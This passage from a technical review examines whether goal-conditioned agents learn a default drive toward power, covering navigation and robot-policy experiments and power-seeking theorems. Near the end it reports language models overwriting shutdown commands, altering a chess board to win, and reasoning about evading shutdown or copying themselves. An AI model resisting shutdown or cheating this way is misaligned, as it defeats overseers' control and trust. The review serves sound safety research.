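Sridhar, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *NoMaD*, trained a single navigation policy to work with or without a goal, which is given as a photograph of the destination. The training data came from more than 100 hours of real-world driving by several kinds of robot. During training, a mask hides the photograph with probability 0.5, and the network learns to predict the recorded movements either way. At test time, the operator switches the mask on to make the robot explore.

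Without a goal, the network has to represent several good directions at a junction. Averaging a left turn and a right turn may steer the robot into the wall between them. NoMaD therefore uses a diffusion model, which starts from random numbers and refines them into a sequence of movements, so different starting numbers can lead to different turns. The comparison covered both searching an unknown place for a goal and navigating a place the robot had already mapped.

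| Method | Success in exploration | Collisions per run | Success in navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoMaD | 98% | 0.2 | 90% |
| Masked policy that picks from discrete actions | 90% | 2.0 | 60% |
| Generated images as subgoals | 77% | 1.7 | 90% |
| Random training images as subgoals | 70% | 2.7 | 90% |
| Masked policy that predicts one average movement | 50% | 1.0 | 30% |
| Earlier model of likely goals | 30% | 4.0 | 15% |

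Masking alone was not enough, since two other methods also used it. In a separate comparison, NoMaD matched a policy trained only to explore, with 98 per cent success, and one trained only to reach goals, with 92 per cent. The way the network processed images also mattered. Three alternative designs, which hid the goal in other ways, succeeded in only 32 to 68 per cent of runs.

The 98 per cent figure is for a whole system, in which a separate planner sends the robot toward the edge of the area it has explored. The masked policy supplies plausible, safe movements, such as following a hallway. An average demonstrator would move the same way, so these movements don't show that the policy values places with many exits.

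Designers can also choose the default behaviour by recording demonstrations of it. Curtis, Azulay and Sintov (2024), in *Embodiment-Agnostic Navigation Policy Trained with Visual Demonstrations*, used the same kind of mask for a robot that follows people. They added recordings with no target in view to give the policy more examples of avoiding obstacles.

### Blank and irrelevant instructions

Vision-language-action models control robots from camera images and a written instruction. Most learn by imitation, so without an instruction they should do whatever the demonstrators usually did in a similar scene.

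Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LangForce* by training a model with no instructions. The table gives success rates in per cent for RoboCasa and for LIBERO, a benchmark with four sets of tasks.

| Test tasks | With instructions | Without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 47.8 | 44.6 |
| LIBERO Object | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8 | 90.2 |
| LIBERO Long | 92.0 | 86.0 |
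| LIBERO Goal | 97.4 | 9.8 |

In LIBERO Goal, the same scene appears with several tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer or on a stove. In the other LIBERO sets, the task can be inferred from the scene. If n tasks are equally common in a scene, an imitator that picks one at random succeeds with probability 1/n, so a success rate of 9.8 per cent is about what one would expect with ten tasks.

Lian and colleagues explain the pattern with an inequality:

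I(instruction; action | image) ≤ H(instruction | image)

The left side is the mutual information between instruction and action, given the image, and the right side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. If each scene has only one task, the right side is zero, so the model can learn to predict the recorded actions without using the instruction. Their remedy rewards actions that make the instruction easier to infer. It raised the success rate from 55.2 to 66.5 per cent on four tasks in a simulator that looks different from the training scenes.

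Other researchers removed the instruction only at test time. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a blank instruction hardly affected OpenVLA-OFT's success on LIBERO Object but clearly reduced it on LIBERO Long. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a version of the same model, given gibberish or no text, succeeded on 100 per cent of Object attempts, 82 to 86 per cent of Spatial attempts and 10 per cent of Goal attempts. A version trained separately for Spatial tasks succeeded on only 61 to 64 per cent of Spatial attempts, and tended to fail completely on some tasks and succeed on others. These models never saw a blank instruction in training, so a blank can disrupt their behaviour as well as remove information.

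An instruction can also affect a robot's movements without determining its target. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) reports that random sentences generally changed a policy's predicted actions more than naming a different object in the scene did. The researchers could read the newly named object from the network's features, yet the robot still went for the original one. In *EndoVLA-OOV* (2026), a policy for steering an endoscope also changed its predicted movements when the instruction was blank, but a change in movement alone doesn't show where the robot will end up.

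### Goals outside the training range

An unfamiliar goal gives the network information, but the network may not know how to use it. In a two-stream critic, the goal-agnostic component comes from the average goal embedding, ψ̄. The effect of an unfamiliar goal therefore depends on where its embedding falls:

- Near ψ̄, the critic ranks states by their goal-agnostic component, and the agent moves toward central states.
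- Near zero, all states have similar values, and the agent has little preference.
- Near −ψ̄, the ranking is reversed, and the agent prefers traps.

The embedding could also be close to that of one familiar goal, and training on familiar goals does not determine which of these happens. So an agent's response to one strange goal is weak evidence about its response to another, or to a blank goal.

Imitation policies tend to fall back on a familiar task. When Fei and colleagues replaced the object in both the instruction and the goal, for example asking for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robots usually still went for the original object. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a more extreme case where a policy reached for a bottle of salad dressing that was no longer in the scene and closed its gripper on air. These robots seem to have learned a movement for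 each scene, so a new goal has little effect on what they do.

### One distant goal and no reward

A contrastive agent can do much better with a goal it has never reached. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) gave such an agent the same difficult goal on every attempt, with no rewards, demonstrations or easier goals. In three tasks, a simulated robot arm had to put a block in a bin, a lid on a box or a peg in a hole. The agent first succeeded after an average of 9,329 attempts with the block, 3,197 with the lid and 15,895 with the peg, while random actions never succeeded in 600,000 attempts at each task. Before its first success, the agent learned to move its hand, then to push objects, and then to pick them up.

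The agent also did better than one that practised on a range of easy and hard goals chosen by people. Exploration was poor when a single network replaced the critic's dot product of two embeddings. The actor trained on many goals taken from the agent's experience, and training it only on the difficult goal made the results worse. Liu and colleagues had no theory of why the method explored so well.

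*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation of emergent exploration based on how similar each state's embedding is to the goal's, measured by ψ(s) · ψ(g).

1. Training makes the embedding of a state and action resemble the average embedding of the states that follow. The actor therefore behaves as if similarity to the goal were a reward.
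2. At first, all states have nearly the same embedding, so they all resemble the goal.
3. The contrastive loss requires the network to tell states apart, and whatever their embeddings have in common doesn't help. Embeddings have length 1. If 0.9 of that length points toward the goal, only 0.44 is left at right angles to it for telling states apart. Training therefore removes the shared part from states the agent has visited.
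4. Unvisited states still resemble the goal, so the agent goes there next.
5. Once the agent reaches the goal, the goal becomes a positive example for the states on the way. Their similarity rises, and the agent repeats the successful route.

They proved that similarity falls to zero in a simplified case where the goal's embedding stays fixed. They also tested the explanation directly by giving a patch of a maze the same embedding as the goal. The agent often made a detour through the patch, even on attempts that went on to reach the real goal. When they gave one room the opposite embedding, the agent avoided it. A table of embeddings produced the same effect, so the effect does not require a neural network. A table that stored each similarity as a separate number needed about 100 times as much experience. The argument in step 3 still has a gap, because it depends on embeddings of fixed length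 and those in the 2024 study were not fixed in length.

The two studies' results also differ when the agent can never reach its goal. In the 2024 study, an agent with an impossible goal in a maze seemed to head for it, got stuck and left many places unvisited. In the 2025 study, an agent in a small four-room maze had a random vector as its goal and gradually moved through all the rooms. The vector didn't correspond to any location, which may explain why the agent didn't get stuck near one.

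This kind of exploration leads the agent to unfamiliar states, whether or not they offer many options. In the five-state world, the agent would eventually enter the pit, because the pit would be the last state that still resembled its goal. This does little harm if every attempt starts again at C, but a QMDP agent does the opposite.

Exploration of this kind may not be enough for much longer tasks. Park, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration*, added a planner that places waypoints between the current state and the goal. A learned rotation of the embeddings represents one stage of the route to the goal. The planner tries different numbers of rotations, favours the number that best aligns the current state with the goal, and spaces the waypoints along the arc between them. Their agent learned to build towers of up to eight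 cubes without rewards or demonstrations. Established exploration methods never succeeded at this task in a billion steps. The agent was much less successful with a fixed number of waypoints.

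## Whether training leaves a default drive toward power, up to 2026

Without a clear goal, the agents in earlier experiments mostly did what their training had prepared them to do. The more general default-drive hypothesis is that a network trained on many goals learns early, or especially strongly, which states are good for most of them, and keeps moving toward those states when its goal is faint, unfamiliar or missing.

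A default drive toward power is different from seeking power as a means to a known goal. Suppose five agents with accurate values stand at D in the five-state world, each with a different state as its goal. Four stay out of the pit, and the one whose goal is the pit walks in. If all five followed the shared part of the value function instead, none would walk in. The agents have a default drive only in the second case, although someone who didn't know their goals could predict in either case that most of them would avoid the pit.

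### How the shared part could take over

The most plausible mechanism involves the first factor of the table of goal values, which is close to the average over goals. Consider a two-stream critic whose embeddings are simply adjustable lists of numbers, all starting near zero. Gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the numbers a little to reduce the error, trains it on every entry of the table equally often. In an idealised version of this process, the strength a of each factor grows according to

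da/dt = 2a(σ − a)

where t is training time and σ is the factor's singular value, which is also its final strength. The square of σ is the part of the table's sum of squares that the factor accounts for. A factor with a larger σ therefore grows faster as well as ending up stronger. In the five-state world at γ = 0.9, σ is 4.20 for the first factor and 0.93 for the second. If both start at 0.001, the first reaches half its final strength at t = 1.0 and the second at t = 3.7.

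For much of the time in between, the critic ranks the states in the same order for every goal. As in the earlier example with one factor, an agent whose goal is A prefers C to B, so it moves from D to C and stops there, two steps short of its goal. It continues to B only when the second factor reaches about 80 per cent of its final strength, at about t = 4.4.

More training ends this delay, so a lasting drive needs another cause, such as a weak goal signal. Suppose the critic is fully trained, but the goal embedding it receives is a weighted average, with weight w on the actual goal's embedding and 1 − w on the average goal embedding. In a dot-product critic, each action's score is then the same weighted average of its score for the actual goal and its average score across goals. With the exact action values for the five-state world, an agent at C whose goal is A heads toward A if w is above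 0.15, but an agent at D whose goal is the pit enters it only if w is above 0.87.

The shared part hardly affects ordinary navigation here, because the cells are about equally good in general, but it can determine whether the agent takes an irreversible step. If trained agents have a default drive toward power, it should be easiest to find where the goal requires them to give up options permanently, for example by shutting down.

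The calculations show that the mechanism is possible, but not that it occurs in practice. An unfamiliar goal may have an embedding far from the average. Critics trained by temporal-difference learning also tend to learn values for nearby goals before distant ones, which could change the order in which the factors appear.

### Why the shared part may leave no drive

Part of what a critic learns about a state can have no effect on behaviour. Suppose its action values have the form

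Q(s,a,g) = b(s) + c(s,a,g)

where b(s) depends only on the present state. When the agent compares its actions in s, b(s) appears in every score and cancels. The same happens if an actor-critic uses b(s) as a baseline for judging how well an action turned out. Raising the baseline makes every action in that state look worse by the same amount, which on average favours none of them. A critic can therefore represent very clearly how good the present state is without pushing the agent anywhere.

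The shared value of the *next* state doesn't cancel, because different actions lead to different states. At D, entering the pit lowers the state term by 0.742. But in an accurate critic, this drop is part of the true score for the agent's goal. If the goal is A, the agent loses its chance of reaching A. If the goal is the pit, the interaction rises by 0.742 and cancels the drop. So the state term gives the agent no reason to avoid the pit beyond those its goal supplies.

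Designers sometimes add a general measure of progress to an agent's reward to speed up learning. The effect depends on how they add it. In potential-based shaping, they choose a number Φ(s) for every state and pay a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for each step from s to s′. Over a whole run, the bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

because every later term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The total depends only on where the agent starts, so the same policies remain optimal. (If episodes can end, Φ has to be zero at the end, or a term is left over.)

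Suppose the agent is at D, its goal is the pit, and it receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends there. Let Φ be twice the row average. Entering the pit, staying at D and moving to C all bring the same total bonus of −1.884, so the agent still enters the pit to collect a goal reward worth 10. But if the designers give the agent twice the row average directly as a reward at every step, the pit is worth 10 + 4 = 14 and moving to C is worth 19.2, so the agent moves to C instead of pursuing its goal.

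An agent can acquire a drive toward states that are good for many goals if someone rewards it for being in them, as Krakovna and co-authors did in their 2020 study of future tasks. Otherwise, the drive can only come from errors that survive training. These could be errors in the critic, or in an actor that formed habits while the critic still treated all goals alike.

### Training processes that can be retargeted

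Turner and colleagues proved their theorems for optimal policies and expected later work to extend them to learned ones. Turner and Tadepalli tried to do this in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. Their argument requires only that changing some parameter, such as the reward function, can redirect the agent's choice, not that the agent is optimal.

In the simplest example, Pac-Man can die at once or survive to reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the parameter assigns 10 to death, 5 to the cherry and 0 to the apple, and the agent dies. Swapping the values of death and the cherry makes it choose the cherry, and swapping those of death and the apple makes it choose the apple. Every setting that leads to death therefore has two variants that lead to survival.

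In general, let A and B be two sets of outcomes. A decision-maker is n-retargetable from A to B if there are n ways of permuting the parameter that meet three conditions:

- Each one turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B.
- The new settings are all allowed.
- Different permutations never produce the same new setting.

The proof works by counting settings. If k settings in an orbit favour A, each of the n permutations turns them into k settings that favour B. These n groups don't overlap, so at least nk settings in the orbit favour B. The argument doesn't depend on how the agent decides, so it also applies to one that picks outcomes at random.

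Turner and Tadepalli apply this to training by treating the training process as the decision-maker. The reward function is the parameter, and the outcome is what the trained policy does. Their example is Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player collects items in a series of rooms. Suppose the final reward gives a different positive weight to each item the player holds, and training explores far enough to find a key in the first room and a sword three rooms away. If the trained policy stays in the first room, the key must have a higher weight than the sword. Swapping the two weights then produces a policy that leaves.

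In Montezuma's Revenge, DQN explores too poorly to leave the first room, whatever the reward weights. Turner and Tadepalli infer that better training methods will usually be more retargetable, and speculate that sufficiently advanced methods will produce power-seeking agents for most rewards. They reasoned about the game and did not train agents to test this.

Under the theorem, most parameter settings lead to whichever set of outcomes has more room for retargeting, and this set doesn't always involve more power. At the start of the game, the player has five possible actions, one of which is climbing down the ladder. If a training process can be redirected only among these actions, most settings lead to one of the other four, even if climbing down is the only way to survive. The theorem implies power-seeking only if the parameter selects among longer-term outcomes and most of these require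 power.

The theorem also does not support the default-drive hypothesis. If the parameter is the goal, an agent that goes to C whatever its goal can't be retargeted, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. One could still retarget the training process by changing something else, such as the distribution of training goals, but the theorem would then describe tendencies across differently trained agents.

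### Goals that fit the training

An agent may also learn a goal different from the one its designers rewarded. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions under which the agent's actions in the states it visited during training are optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the goals of getting the coin and reaching the end both fit the agent's training. When other researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

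Krakovna and Kramar then consider a new state in which the agent can shut down or carry on. Shutting down leads to a final state that the agent visits only once. Carrying on leads to states that it can visit again and again. Their proof has three steps:

1. Suppose a compatible goal makes shutdown optimal. The shutdown state must then have a higher reward than any state the agent could revisit often enough to count more than once after discounting.
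2. Swap the rewards of the shutdown state and one of these revisitable states. The high reward is now available repeatedly, so carrying on is better.
3. The new goal is still compatible with training, because neither state appeared there.

With n such revisitable states, each goal that favours shutdown has n different variants that favour carrying on, so at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour carrying on, ignoring ties. With nine such states, the share is at least 90 per cent.

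The discount factor determines which states count. If the agent needs k steps to reach a state and can then stay there, the discounted number of visits is γᵏ⁻¹/(1 − γ), which has to be above 1 for the state to count. The state can be up to 22 steps away at γ = 0.9, but only one step away at γ = 0.5.

The conclusion also depends on no reward being negative. In Foster and Dayan's mazes, every move earned a reward of −1 except the one that reached the goal. If an agent there could shut down for a total reward of −1, it would do so whenever its goal was more than two steps away. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the world is finite, that the agent can't get back from the new state to any state it saw in training, that it learned a goal at all, and that this goal is drawn at random from the compatible set. Clark notes in *The Veto Variable* (2026) that the result is a proof, not an experiment,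 and that it replaces the idealisation of optimal behaviour with one about compatible goals.

The last two assumptions have drawn the strongest criticism, including from Turner. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* already warned that reward changes a network during training without ensuring that it will pursue reward in new situations. Turner has since called optimal policies a misleading guide to trained systems and argued that Krakovna and Kramar's assumptions are unlikely to hold for real networks. A later essay, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, criticises prominent counting arguments in AI safety and says the field is partly founded on confused ideas.

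In one of Turner's examples, a network learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. In new mazes, it tended to go to that corner and to search for cheese more strongly there. Most reward functions that fit the training assign arbitrary rewards in the new mazes, so one picked at random would almost never have predicted this behavior. Krakovna accepted that the assumption about goals is strong and might fail, but replied that the theorem is meant to predict only power-seeking, which many different goals have in common. That reply still relies on the arbitrary goals being representative of the goals networks learn, and the maze result suggests they are not.

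### Being useful and being pursued

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that arguments about power-seeking often run together:

- **Goal realization.** Certain things, such as power, would help achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal pursuit.** A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic goal pursuit.** They would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

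Thorstad notes that money would help him achieve many goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and about fairness. Similarly, a high row average supports only the claim that a state is useful for many goals, not that an agent would pursue it. A default drive is one possible reason for pursuit, because an agent with that drive would seek generally useful states without having to find them useful for its own goal. Whether the agent would go to extremes to reach them would still depend on how strong the drive is and what it competes with.

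One of Thorstad's three objections to the argument from the 2021 theorems is that they concern avoiding shutdown, while the disputed claim is that agents would want to disempower people in the first place. Another is that designers could exploit the theorems by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. With enough states in Dreamland, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it.

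The same thing happens to the goal-agnostic component in the five-state world. Suppose the pit is replaced with m linked states, each one step from all the others, with a single entrance from D. If all the states are equally likely goals and γ = 0.9, the states in the pit have the highest row averages once m reaches 39. An agent with a default drive based on this average would then enter the pit. Thorstad agrees it is reasonable to reply that a capable agent would see the 39 states as practically the same, but points out that this reply gives up counting states as a guide to what agents want. In a trained critic, the result would depend on which states appeared as separate goals in training and how similar their embeddings were.

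Thorstad's remaining objection is that we learn little about what an agent will do by permuting its values. A person may prefer helping an old lady across the street to robbing her. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more permutations in which the person prefers a crime, but it doesn't make a crime much more likely, because upbringing made some values far more probable than others. Training could do the same for an artificial agent.

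*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) offers a more general defence of convergence, partly in response to Thorstad's earlier paper on the theorems, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Tarsney drops the assumption that agents maximise a discounted sum of rewards. His agents maximise expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how much they value each possible final outcome. He describes a situation by the lotteries available in it, meaning all the probability distributions over outcomes that the agent could bring about from there.

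The agent's utilities are random, subject to three conditions. They favour no outcome in advance, no assignment of utilities is impossible, and the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes. Tarsney then proves two main results in favour of power-seeking:

- If one situation offers every lottery that another does and at least one more, the agent is more likely to choose the first.
- If the smaller set lies entirely in the interior of the larger one, so that the larger set extends beyond it in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose the larger set.

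The second result also means that the agent will accept a small enough chance of a bad outcome to gain the power of a position with the larger set.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so neither option's set of possibilities contains the other's. Tarsney proves that no ranking of *all* situations can predict what random agents are more likely to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6.

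| Agent's utilities | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for one outcome, 1 for the other three | 1 | 0.83 |
| 1 for one outcome, 0 for the other three | 0.33 | 0.5 |

Which option gives more power depends on what kind of goals agents have. An agent that is easy to please wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants to make the one good outcome more likely. Tarsney concludes that convergence may have little predictive value in a world with many powerful parties, where seeking power has drawbacks and closes off other options. It has more predictive value if an agent could gain nearly absolute power, which would let it bring about almost any outcome.

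Tarsney also considers agents that dislike power-seeking itself, as Thorstad's law-abiding non-robber might. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, such an aversion is no more likely than an attraction to power, so the general tendency toward power could remain. Thorstad objects that we do know something, because training selects the preferences. Tarsney accepts that he has given no reason to think real agents' goals are close to random, so the two disagree less on this point than their conclusions suggest.

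Neither argument directly concerns a default drive. In Tarsney's framework, the observer doesn't know the agent's goal, but the agent does, and it gives up power whenever its goal requires that. The default-drive hypothesis is about an agent whose own network receives too little information about the goal, so a theorem about the observer's ignorance can't establish how that agent would behave.

### What experiments can distinguish

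An agent starting at D in the five-state world illustrates what a direct test would need. The last row of the table assumes the recordings from the earlier imitation example, in which demonstrators started at C and stopped at their goals.

| Explanation | Goal A | Goal P | No goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate values for each goal | Walks to A | Enters the pit | No prediction |
| Default drive, with a very weak goal signal | Stops at C | Moves to C | Moves to C |
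| Copying the average demonstrator | Enters the pit | Enters the pit | Enters the pit |

The most informative goal is the pit, because an agent trying to reach it gains nothing by avoiding it. With goal A, avoiding the pit is sensible anyway, so a test that recorded only whether the agent avoided it could not detect a default drive. The test also needs demonstrations or rewards that would lead the agent somewhere else if it merely repeated what it had learned.

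Researchers could then check the mechanism by calculating each state's average value over a fixed set of goals and tracking during training whether the agent moves toward states where this average is high. In a two-stream critic, they could also subtract φ(s) · ψ̄, the part of the value due to the average goal embedding, without retraining. If an agent that had avoided its assigned pit now entered it, that part would be the likely cause of the earlier avoidance.

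In tests with masked and unfamiliar goals, NoMaD's robots moved much as the recorded drivers had, imitation policies tended to repeat familiar tasks, and contrastive agents tended to move toward places they hadn't visited. These studies did not compare the agents' movements with an average over goals or a formal measure of power. No known experiment isolates the default-drive hypothesis in an agent trained on many goals.

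Tests on language models usually look for a particular behaviour that would count as power-seeking. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI scheming, describes one in which models were solving a series of maths problems when they were instructed to shut down. They sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly told not to. In another test, models playing chess against the strong program Stockfish occasionally altered the board in their favour, especially when told that they could not win by normal play.

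In both tests, the model had a task that the misbehaviour could have helped it complete. The results are therefore compatible with ordinary pursuit of a goal at the expense of other instructions. They can't show that the model would have resisted shutdown without a task, or with a task that required shutdown.

In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (October 2026), Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson varied the stage of training instead. They tested 16 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open language model trained first to imitate example answers, then on preferred and rejected answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Each version responded to the same 76 prompts about behaviour such as evading shutdown, copying itself or hiding what it was doing. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each response contained reasoning of this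 kind.

| Stage | Responses with such reasoning |
|---|---|
| After imitation | 25.0% |
| After preference training | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

If a model learned a general attraction to power first and the details of its tasks later, one might expect an early rise followed by a decline. But the rise started during preference training, before reinforcement learning began. The peak is also uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 34 to 58 per cent. At that stage, the judgements of a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, matched those of GPT-4o on only 55 per cent of the responses.

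The overall fall is better supported. Between the imitation stage and the final version, 13 prompts stopped producing such reasoning and three started. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2 per cent of the time. The paper gives two different p-values for its comparison of average scores, 0.015 in the abstract and 0.009 in the main text, but both support a fall. The rate also fell in a preliminary test of a larger version of the model, from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent. The limit of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) per response may have contributed to the fall if later versions reasoned for longer and ran out of space.

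Alparslan and colleagues also checked whether the prompts' wording explained the fall. They labelled each prompt by whether it used harmful language, served a social good or described people as an obstacle. The labels together explained 15 per cent of the variation in scores, and removing a pattern associated with harmful language left the fall unchanged. But they did not test the same scenario with different goals or with no goal. Their results are evidence against the idea that this kind of reinforcement learning steadily increases power-seeking reasoning, but provide little evidence about a default drive. The results also concern what the models wrote, which may differ from what they would do as agents.

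The same caution applies to an exchange that Thorstad offers as evidence against extreme misalignment. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused on moral grounds, which shows that it could recognise the plan as wrong, but not how it would act during a long task.

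A more direct test on language models could keep the opportunity to resist shutdown the same and change only the task. The first prompt would give the model a task that requires it to keep running, the second a task that is already finished, the third the task of shutting down, and the fourth no task. If the model resisted shutdown only in the first case, that would suggest it was trying to finish its task. Resistance in all four cases would be better evidence of a default drive, although the model might also be repeating a pattern from its training text, such as stories about machines that refuse to be switched off. Researchers would have to vary the training as well as the prompt to separate these explanations, for instance by comparing models trained on the same text but on different ranges of goals.
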